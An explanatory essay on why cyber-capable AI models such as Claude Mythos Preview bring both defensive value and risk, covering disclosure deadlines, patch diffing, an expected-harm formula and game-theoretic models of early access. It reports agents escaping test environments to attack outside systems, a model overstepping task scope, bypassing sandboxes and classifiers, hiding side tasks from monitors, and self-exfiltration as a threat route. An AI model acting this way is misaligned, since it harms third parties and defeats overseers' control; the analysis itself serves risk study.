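# Why the AI models most useful for cyber defence also carry the most risk

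## Software flaws, AI models and the two kinds of risk

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Some are general-purpose models that are very good with code, and others have been adapted for security work. Defenders and attackers both want such models because old software is full of undiscovered flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, the American company Anthropic argued that the abilities that make a model dangerous when misused also make it invaluable for repairing important software. Such a model can also do damage that no user asked for, and Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

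### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. In an invented example, a small open-source library unpacks compressed attachments for a dozen e-mail programs. Every compressed file begins with a header that gives the unpacked size of its contents. The library reserves that much memory, then copies in the unpacked contents without checking that they fit. If the header gives a size of 100 bytes but the contents take up 5,000, the library overwrites 4,900 bytes of neighbouring memory. Someone who chooses those bytes carefully can make the computer run their own instructions. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it.

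If all goes well, the next steps follow the order set out in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and vulnerability research that has not yet been peer reviewed. A researcher reads the code and notices the missing check. To prove that the flaw is real, she builds a file that crashes the e-mail program every time. She reports the flaw to the volunteers who maintain the library. They reproduce the crash, judge how serious it is, write a patch (a change that removes the vulnerability), make sure that ordinary attachments still open, and release the new version.

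None of this protects anyone until the e-mail companies build the new library into their own programs and users, such as a hospital with 3,000 computers, install the update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, called the first delay the "upstream patch gap". The plain "patch gap" is the time between the release of an update and its installation. Both can be long. Research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that companies sometimes take more than six months to install a fix for client software on 90% of their computers. Some of the delay is sensible caution, because a bad update can take down a working system. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug company Bayer, said that companies normally allow seven to ten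 days to test a patch on a few isolated systems before installing it on those that face the internet.

### Where the attacker's path splits off

An attacker can depart from this process at two points. The first is before the patch exists, if he notices the missing check himself. He then needs only an exploit, which is a working procedure or program that uses the vulnerability. He doesn't have to convince the maintainers or keep ordinary attachments working, and one unpatched computer is enough for him, while the hospital has to update all 3,000.

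The second point comes when the maintainers publish their patch, and the path from there is even shorter. A published fix reveals the flaw it closes, so attackers compare the old version of the program with the new one, a technique known as patch diffing. In the invented case, the two versions differ by a single line that compares the declared size with the real one, and a skilled reader can tell from that line what sort of file would exploit the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nothing marks it as a security fix. The risk to the hospital can therefore rise on the day the patch is published.

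For a long time the work of diffing gave defenders some room. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, recall that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw behind it, and that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. ("N-day" is the trade's word for a vulnerability that is already public but still open on some machines.)

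Security researchers responded to these delays with coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maker a fixed period, usually 90 days, to fix it before the details are published. The deadline is meant to put pressure on the maker. Google Project Zero explains that before it set a deadline, many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws it reported.

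Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days also carries the risk that someone else will find it in the meantime. That risk used to be low. One older estimate, which Lbath and colleagues quote, is that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days if the rate is even. The risk now looks higher. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw that was under an embargo of just five days. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated the embargo so that distributors could prepare their patches together, but third parties who had found the flaw independently broke it within hours.

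In November 2026, two of the organisations that report many such flaws abandoned the old figure. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero will shorten the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a finished patch, so the volunteers' repair work and the hospital's testing must now fit within the same period. Three days later, Anthropic cut its own period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, though it may negotiate when a flaw cannot be fixed quickly (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

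It is uncertain whether software makers can keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will burn out and give up. Silvanovich answered that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Commercial vendors have been slower. Lbath and colleagues sampled advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which allows vendors 120 days, and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Vendors may need about that long, or they may take whatever time they are given. The new deadlines will help show which is true.

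### What an AI agent adds

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next command. Agents are useful for this work because they can read code, use the same tools as a human analyst, and start over as many times as someone is willing to pay for.

Reading code matters because older automated testing mostly works by feeding a program enormous numbers of inputs and waiting for a crash. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

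The test by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic shows how tools and repetition work together. They gave agents a Linux machine with a command line, a text editor and no internet connection. Each agent received a published security fix for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, along with working copies of that component from before and after the fix. It could study the change, write a test file, run it, see whether the old copy crashed, and revise. An automatic grader accepted a file only if it crashed the old copy and left the new one running, which showed that the agent had hit the intended flaw. The researchers ran every model three times on each of 18 fixes, and the best three models another 50 times, though few human experts would start over that often on the same bug.

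Crashing a program falls short of a full attack, so the team then asked for complete exploits. Mythos Preview produced its first in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the Firefox release that contained the patch. In a parallel test on Windows, without access to source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Each cost about $2,000 in computing fees on average. Microsoft's managed update service, which is quick by industry standards, doesn't force a restart until day 11.

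A developer ran these tests on its own models, and the Firefox part used the browser's JavaScript component alone. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases.

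Agents may not even need the patch to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found one before the public fix came out, starting from a rough idea of the flaw. One anecdote proves little, but it casts doubt on Willis's judgement a year earlier that naming an affected product within a week of the report would not really help attackers.

It is harder to say how much real attackers have sped up. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, a model she calls reasonable though imperfect, and vendors told Jones of an attack that began six hours and 40 minutes after a patch. Lbath and colleagues looked for a speed-up in public records and found none. Among flaws that reached the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing was two to five days in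 every year from 2022 to 2026. The catalogue contains only attacks that someone noticed and confirmed, so it could miss many others. On present evidence, fast exploitation is possible and cheap, but nobody has shown that it is common. This is little comfort to the hospital, because two to five days is already shorter than the week or more that careful testing takes.

AI models can help defenders too. The researcher who found the missing check could have had an agent find it for her, and the volunteers could have had one draft the patch. But a developer cannot easily build a model that helps only defenders. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: finding a flaw, proving it, writing a patch and checking the patch. Only writing patches is mainly defensive. With little more work, the file that proves the library's flaw to its maintainers could be turned into one that attacks the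 hospital. Specialists call such abilities dual use, meaning that they can be used for both protection and harm.

### Misuse, misalignment and honest mistakes

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to do harm on purpose. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. The agents handled most of the tactical work. This was misuse because the users intended the harm and the agents did what they wanted.

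Alignment risk is the risk that a model itself takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment and then attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the attacks were out-of-scope actions because the agents' task did not authorise them to act against those systems.

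A separate problem is that a model can stay within its task and still make an honest mistake, such as writing a patch that fixes one vulnerability but creates another. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities in this way. Human programmers do this too, and the usual remedy, having a second person review and test the patch, works for both.

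Misuse and alignment risk need different remedies. A developer can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are and by running a blocking classifier, a separate filter that stops requests or answers flagged as dangerous. Checking customers does very little to reduce alignment risk, because a trustworthy security team can start an agent that then enters somebody else's network without permission. Alignment failures are harder to distinguish from honest mistakes than from misuse. Suppose a test is badly configured and the agent is told that a real company's server is part of the exercise. The people who set up the test are partly responsible for the resulting break-in, and how much blame the model bears depends on what it had reason to notice.

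### The developers and the question of access

Anthropic's restricted models are the Mythos models, from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has its Cyber line, made for security work, and GPT-6 Astra, a general model whose strongest cyber abilities OpenAI keeps from the public. Google's restricted model is Gemini 4 Argon.

This kind of restriction is called gated access. The developer releases a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has vetted. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3, and the developer cannot take them back once it has published them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

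For the invented library, early access to the model would be valuable if it went to the volunteers who maintain the library and the e-mail companies that ship it. It would help the hospital less, because the hospital still has to install the fixed version, and it would not help a maintainer whom no AI developer thought to invite. A wider release would reach those people, but it would also reach anyone who wants to attack them, and each additional user adds another place where an agent can exceed its instructions. If usefulness and danger rise together, developers have to decide who should get the model and when.

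## Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

Anthropic made two claims about Claude Mythos Preview that seem to conflict. In the model's system card, a report on its tested capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was by a wide margin the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

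The company reconciled the two by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide's skill can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs, which can more than offset the extra care.

The best-aligned model can still carry the greatest risk. Alignment describes how a model tends to behave when someone gives it a task, but the total harm to expect from its use also depends on how much work people give it and what it can break.

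Anthropic gives three reasons why greater ability raises the risk. When a capable model misbehaves or badly misunderstands what its user wanted, it can do more damage, especially if it is very good at breaking into computers. It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so a casual check catches less. And because it usually works well, people give it more work and wider access, and watch it less closely. Anthropic saw this among its own staff, who used Mythos Preview more broadly than earlier models and often checked on it less.

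### The argument as a multiplication

Four quantities are enough to make the argument exact:

**expected harm = N × p × s × H**

N is the number of tasks people delegate to the model. For each task, p is the chance that the model takes an out-of-scope action. s is the chance that such an action succeeds because no person, filter or access control stops it in time. H is the average harm when it succeeds.

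Suppose one of the e-mail companies from the earlier example sets an agent to look for flaws in its software. The agent runs into a permissions error, finds a colleague's password in a file and tries it on a server nobody had mentioned. Here, p is how often the agent tries something like this. s depends on whether the password works and whether a monitoring system cuts the session off first. H is what the agent then breaks or exposes.

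The figures below are invented to illustrate the argument. One unit of harm is the average harm from a successful out-of-scope action by the old model.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated (N) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times higher |
| Chance of an out-of-scope action per task (p) | 1% | 0.1% | 10 times lower |
| Expected attempts (N × p) | 100 | 100 | none |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | 5% | 40% | 8 times higher |
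| Harm per success (H) | 1 | 5 | 5 times higher |
| Total expected harm | 5 | 200 | 40 times higher |

The new model is ten times less likely to overstep on any single task, but its total expected harm is forty times higher. It does ten times as many tasks, so both models make about 100 attempts to overstep. Harm rises fortyfold because the new model's attempts succeed eight times as often and do five times as much damage when they succeed.

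N, s and H together have risen 400-fold, so to bring the total back to 5 through better conduct alone, p would have to fall 400-fold from the old rate, from 1% to 0.0025%, or one task in 40,000. If N, s and H each doubled in a year, p would have to fall to an eighth of its value in that year just to keep expected harm constant. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment released with the system card, Anthropic similarly concluded that progress on safeguards has to speed up as capabilities grow.

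A rate as low as one in 40,000 is also very hard to confirm. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent tasks can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a model oversteps on fewer than one in 100 tasks therefore takes about 300 tasks with no failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 40,000 takes about 120,000 such tasks, which is more than the new model's entire workload in the example.

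Those test tasks would also have to resemble real work. Anthropic admits that its automated tests did not reproduce well the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behaviour occurred. It also admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let its staff use them. On every test that isolated the model's own inclinations, all the versions it had used looked safer than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests measure only p, so they can rate one model as safer than another even when its total risk is higher.

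The multiplication treats p and H as unrelated averages, but they may rise together. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tended to overstep when it hit a technical obstacle. Hard tasks probably contain more obstacles, and people save hard tasks for the most capable model. If those tasks also involve the most sensitive systems, the expected harm is larger than the product of the averages. The total also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Two hundred small nuisances add up to the same number as one disaster two hundred times as bad, but few people would be indifferent between them.

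### Attempt and success in Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's risk assessment also separates p from s. Anthropic reasons that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so it judges how likely Mythos Preview is to make an attempt separately from how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. N depends on how people use the model. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely when models can't reliably do complex work and people review everything they produce, but it considers the danger greater when models routinely do the work of senior engineers with very little oversight.

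One of the six routes to harm that Anthropic examined is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters to an outside server and runs there without safeguards. Anthropic found no sign of hidden goals that would lead Mythos Preview to try this, and considered that a moderate reason for reassurance. It considered its monitoring of internal use and the security around the parameters each a weak reason, and the limited damage that an escaped Mythos Preview could do a moderate one. These judgements correspond to p, s and H. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models. An outsider cannot check that conclusion by arithmetic, because Anthropic grades the judgements in words and not as probabilities.

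The assessment is also narrower than the invented example. Anthropic left out misuse and honest mistakes, and it considered only use inside the company because so few outsiders had the model. It focused on actions that could sharply raise the chance of a later catastrophe, so a crashed server would barely count. A company that wants to know whether an agent might damage its network needs a different estimate.

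Anthropic's reasoning also accounts for changes in s as attempts accumulate, which the simple formula leaves out. Some harms need many separate actions, such as quietly spoiling one safety experiment after another. If staff can still reverse the harm, Anthropic argues, catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the others. For example, a monitor that notices only one attempt in twenty has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one of 100 independent attempts. More attempts therefore lead to earlier discovery, so the total harm grows more slowly than N × p.

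That reassurance does not hold when a single action does irreversible damage, because reviewing the logs afterwards cannot undo it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. It also keeps the distinction between what a model is inclined to do and whether safeguards would contain it.

### When the model does as it is told

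A model that never exceeds its instructions has a p of zero, but it can still do great harm if the instructions come from an attacker. The same multiplication applies to misuse if N is the number of harmful requests, p the chance that the model complies, s the chance that the resulting attack works, and H the damage. In these cases, good behaviour means refusing the user.

Anthropic reported that in its adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse Opus 4.6, and that the improvement extended to offensive cyber work. But the risk can still rise if the new model's help is more useful to attackers. If misuse attempts succeed half as often but each success leads to three times as much damage, the expected harm from the same number of attempts rises by half.

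Attackers can also try again. Suppose a model complies with 10% of phrasings of a forbidden request, and its successor complies with 5%. If each phrasing has an independent chance of working, someone who tries 50 gets at least one answer 99.5% of the time from the older model and 92% of the time from the newer one. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account after the first few. But a persistent attacker looks for phrasings that work, so a model's average refusal rate is less reassuring about misuse than its average rate of overstepping is to an honest customer.

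A model that gets better at obeying constraints doesn't always get better at refusing misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September successor, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But it went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and was also more likely to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests run without the filters Anthropic uses in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. This may be partly unavoidable, because honest and hostile requests for dual-use work can look almost the same.

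Gated access works mainly against misuse. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* pointed out that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber skills, not because of worries about its alignment. Limited release also lowers alignment risk, because fewer users delegate fewer tasks. But each vetted user can still run many tasks, and the version they receive may have fewer blocks on cyber work. Those blocks might also have stopped an agent that was attacking the wrong target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the Claude models that entered real companies' systems during tests were running with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off.

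### Where the argument can fail

The increase in risk is avoidable, because somebody chooses N, the number of tasks. In the invented example, a company could give the new model the same 10,000 tasks as the old one. Expected harm would then be 20 instead of 200. That is still four times the old total of 5, because each task carries more expected harm despite the better conduct. The company would have to cut the work to 2,500 tasks to get back to 5.

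Deployers also have some control over H. Anthropic urged its first outside users to keep Mythos Preview out of settings where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. If such limits held H at 1 and the company stayed at 10,000 tasks, expected harm would be 4, slightly less than with the old model, so the better-behaved model would be safer. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on the prediction that people will trust a more capable model with more.

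So far they have. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reported in November that, according to Anthropic, Claude models now write 90% of the company's code. Developers sometimes choose restraint, though. Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such a delay gives people time to lower p and s for the next model, but it doesn't limit the use of existing models.

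Better monitoring could also make the argument fail by lowering s. With 100,000 tasks and the other figures unchanged, s would have to fall from 40% to 1%, so that safeguards stopped 99 attempts in every 100. That is hard to achieve when the monitored model is good at getting around restrictions. Anthropic said its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, but it also thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two safeguards used for the company's most autonomous internal work, sealed-off environments and blocking classifiers. The model had already got past earlier versions of them for harmless purposes. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at finishing hidden side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. s therefore tends to rise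 as models become more capable, unless developers keep spending on the defences.

The formula does not rule out conduct improving faster than everything else grows, and Anthropic believed it had an achievable path to significant improvement. Three days after publication, it clarified that this applied to failures like those it had already identified in Mythos Preview, not to every future alignment risk. It had measured substantial progress, with behaviour related to deception falling by more than half from Opus 4.6, according to the Anthropic system card. A halving is far short of a factor of 400, but that factor comes from invented figures, and Anthropic has not published the measured values of s and H that would show how much improvement the real models need.

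One model combined the best behaviour with the greatest risk in April, but later models have not always been the best-behaved of their time. Anthropic described the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model. Mythos 5.1 then did better than Mythos 5 in the company's main behavioural audit, but slightly worse than Opus 5.

Anthropic's ratings of its own alignment risk have risen, as the argument predicts. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6, then called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than before. By September the rating was "low". It was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger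 thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

But this trend is weak support, because Anthropic grades itself and attaches no numbers to its ratings. It also moved from "very low" to "low" without a new measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but changed the rating because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain.

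Expected harm also has to be weighed against benefits, and a model that does more work does more good. Anthropic judged that the promise of Mythos Preview, above all for cyber defence, justified risks it considered manageable. In the invented example, the new model completes 90,000 extra tasks and adds 195 units of expected harm. If every task brings the same benefit, the added benefit exceeds the added harm when each task is worth more than about 0.002 units, or roughly a 460th of the damage from one successful overstep by the old model. Plenty of security work would easily exceed that. Finding a serious flaw in the attachment library before an attacker does might be worth more than thousands of routine tasks.

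That benefit is harder to achieve than the calculation implies. Finding the flaw doesn't protect the hospital until it installs the patch, whereas an out-of-scope action can do damage immediately. The balance also changes if H includes a small chance of catastrophe, because a few catastrophic cases could outweigh a large number of useful ones. The fact that a model is riskier than its predecessor therefore doesn't settle whether to release it, but a developer who justifies the release by its benefits should be able to show who receives them.

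### Misuse, loss of control and who bears the harm

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should stop viewing Mythos Preview solely as a misuse problem and pay equal attention to loss of control. By this they mean, roughly, what a very capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. The two dangers can also combine, since an unauthorised user could gain access to the model and deliberately or accidentally trigger a failure of control.

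Good evidence supports the imbalance they describe. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for the gravest risks, had so far taken effect mainly against high-stakes misuse by people. Anthropic's current products reflect the same priority. Mythos 5.1 and the public Claude Fable 5.1 have the same parameters, and Anthropic says the public version's extra safeguards target bad actors. Still, Anthropic published a 60-page assessment of alignment risk alongside Mythos Preview, so the criticism applies more to the public debate about the model than to Anthropic's own documents.

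Verma and Tkeshelashvili also reject the mountain-guide comparison, because clients choose to climb and could stay at home. They argue that most people are closer to passengers on a plane in which AI is the engine and, to some extent, the plane itself. The multiplication still applies, since a skilled pilot on a dangerous route poses the same puzzle as a skilled guide. But the objection weakens the reply that N is a matter of choice. The company that delegates ten times as much work gets the gains, while part of the harm may fall on a stranger whose server the agent enters. If the company does not have to pay for that harm, it will tend to delegate more and supervise less than it otherwise would.

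They recommend relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue to operate. They point out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model's agents, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Staging keeps N small while p is still uncertain, and monitoring lowers s while providing evidence about p from real work.

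Small stages provide limited evidence about rare failures. By the same rule of thumb, 2,500 tasks without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.12%, almost fifty times the break-even rate in the example. A limited release to vetted users can serve as an early stage, but only if the developer collects records of what its agents do and waits until it has enough of them before giving more people access.

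## Formal models of who should get a model first

Defenders had head starts long before AI could write exploits, and researchers have tried to work out when delaying disclosure helps. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that decides when to patch it. In the model, the best deadline falls between publishing at once, which reveals the flaw to attackers before a patch exists, and never publishing, which gives the maker little reason to hurry.

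Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra effort favours attackers while effort is low and defenders once it is high. To see how this can happen, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and attackers profit only from flaws that defenders miss. Attackers then have about nine usable flaws if that chance is 10%, 25 if it is 50%, and nine again if it is 90%. Giving everyone powerful AI could therefore help defenders eventually, after a dangerous period in which it helps attackers.

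*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a remedy they can spread easily. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because a patch removes the flaw completely and can reach most users over the internet. Publishing AI research is often less favourable to defenders. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no patch can fix. A cyber-capable model falls in between, because defenders can patch each flaw it finds, but the model can go on finding others.

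Shevlane and Dafoe's main example was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released the model in stages and called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Any head start gained by withholding a model ends when outsiders get something just as good. OpenAI published the largest version 264 days after the announcement (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

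### A laboratory, an attacker and a defender

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long to delay the release of an AI model, rather than the disclosure of a flaw. They argue that AI agents erode the head start that disclosure deadlines gave defenders, because attackers can now rediscover flaws and turn patches into exploits much faster. The defenders' remaining advantage then depends on who has the newest AI model, and the laboratory that built the model controls who gets it.

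Landolt and colleagues describe the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window of W rounds, each representing a week, during which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, everyone gets the new model at once. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 rounds.

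Attacker and defender then race over the same few flaws. Each side makes one move per round and stays at the same step if the move fails. The attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit, after which he can attack in every remaining round. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Each week, 11% of machines install the patch, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this pace on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw, and better AI doesn't speed it up. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also use patch diffing to skip the search for the flaw.

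The speed of the race depends on five rates, each of which is the chance that a move succeeds in a given week. The newest model in the study improved most at building exploits.

| Move | Who makes it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | both | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | attacker | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a shipped patch | attacker | 17% | 29% |
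| Write a patch | defender | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | defender | 29% | 37% |

For every possible window, Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards. They find each side's best move in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on to the start. The answer is the expected damage, where one unit is the harm from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Defender welfare is the negative of that damage, minus a small cost for each action the defender takes. The laboratory then chooses the window that gives the highest payoff:

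**laboratory's payoff = defender welfare − c × weeks withheld from the attacker**

Here c is what a week of delay costs the laboratory, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05.

### Why a gap helps more than a shared improvement

A move with a success rate of 25% takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average waits shows roughly who wins the race. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker needs about 3.2 weeks to find the flaw and 3.8 to build an exploit, or 7.1 in all after rounding. The defender needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, including one for the shipping itself. The same sum for other pairings, using the study's rates and ignoring the patch-comparison route, gives these averages:

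| Attacker's AI model | Defender's AI model | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When the attacker and defender both move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, they both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to three. If only the defender switches, it ships the patch 1.5 weeks before the attacker has an exploit.

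The same result holds in the full game. When both sides move from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Patches and exploits both arrive earlier, but installing the patches still takes nine weeks. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, defender welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

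The defender's extra steps, which Landolt and colleagues blame for the attacker's lead, explain only part of it. When both sides use GPT-4o, the defender has the same extra steps but still finishes first on average, because that model was so bad at building exploits. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the rate for building exploits rose 6.5-fold, while the rate for writing patches rose only about 3.4-fold. A future model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches could give the lead back to defenders without any early-access window. Damage in the game is also most sensitive to those two skills.

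When Landolt and colleagues modelled the release of Mythos Preview with two flaws, the laboratory's best window before public release was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this improved defender welfare by 3.48 and carried a delay penalty of 1.2, for a net gain of 2.28. With one flaw, the best window was 12 weeks. Because adding a single flaw doubles the window, these lengths are no guide for real software, which may have thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues say that their method identifies a strategy but cannot give a precise duration.

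To test whether the strategy held up under uncertainty about the rates, the paper varied them at random 150 times for each of four successive releases. Giving the defender early access was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of these draws. The share was lowest for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A bigger jump opens a bigger gap, which gives the laboratory more reason to accept the delay.

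### What the 80 to 95% rests on

Nobody has measured the five rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results and system cards while playing five different experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The random draws reflect how much these roles disagreed, so they are a poor measure of any error the roles share. Benchmarks also record whether an AI model completes a whole task, and no data exist for converting that into a weekly chance of success at a single step.

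The rules of the game also favour early access. An embargo is almost never the best option, because a window that lasts all 48 weeks costs the laboratory the same and keeps the attacker on the same old model, but gives the defender a better one. That leaves a choice between a window and immediate public release, where the only disadvantage of a longer window is the cost to the laboratory, c. Because c is not public, Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and then picked one at which a window of intermediate length was best. For Mythos Preview, a window of some length was the best option at every cost they tried, but nobody knows whether a real laboratory's costs fall within that range.

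In the game, each side can also see exactly how far the other has got, whereas a real defender doesn't know which flaws an attacker is working on. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender look too strong, but think it doesn't affect the choice of policy because the benefit comes from the gap in ability. They may be right, but full visibility could also exaggerate the value of the window, because a defender who knows which flaws are most urgent can make better use of a faster AI model.

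They also assume that play is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker therefore attacks whenever possible, regardless of expense. Landolt and colleagues call the resulting damage an upper bound, since real attackers would hold back more often. This assumption favours early access, because a window can only prevent attacks that would otherwise have happened. If there were fewer attacks, early access would prevent less damage, while each week of delay would cost the laboratory just as much.

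The biggest simplification is to assume that the laboratory decides when the attacker gets the new ability, so the attacker cannot steal the AI model, use a customer's account or download a rival model that is nearly as good.

### When restriction delays the wrong people

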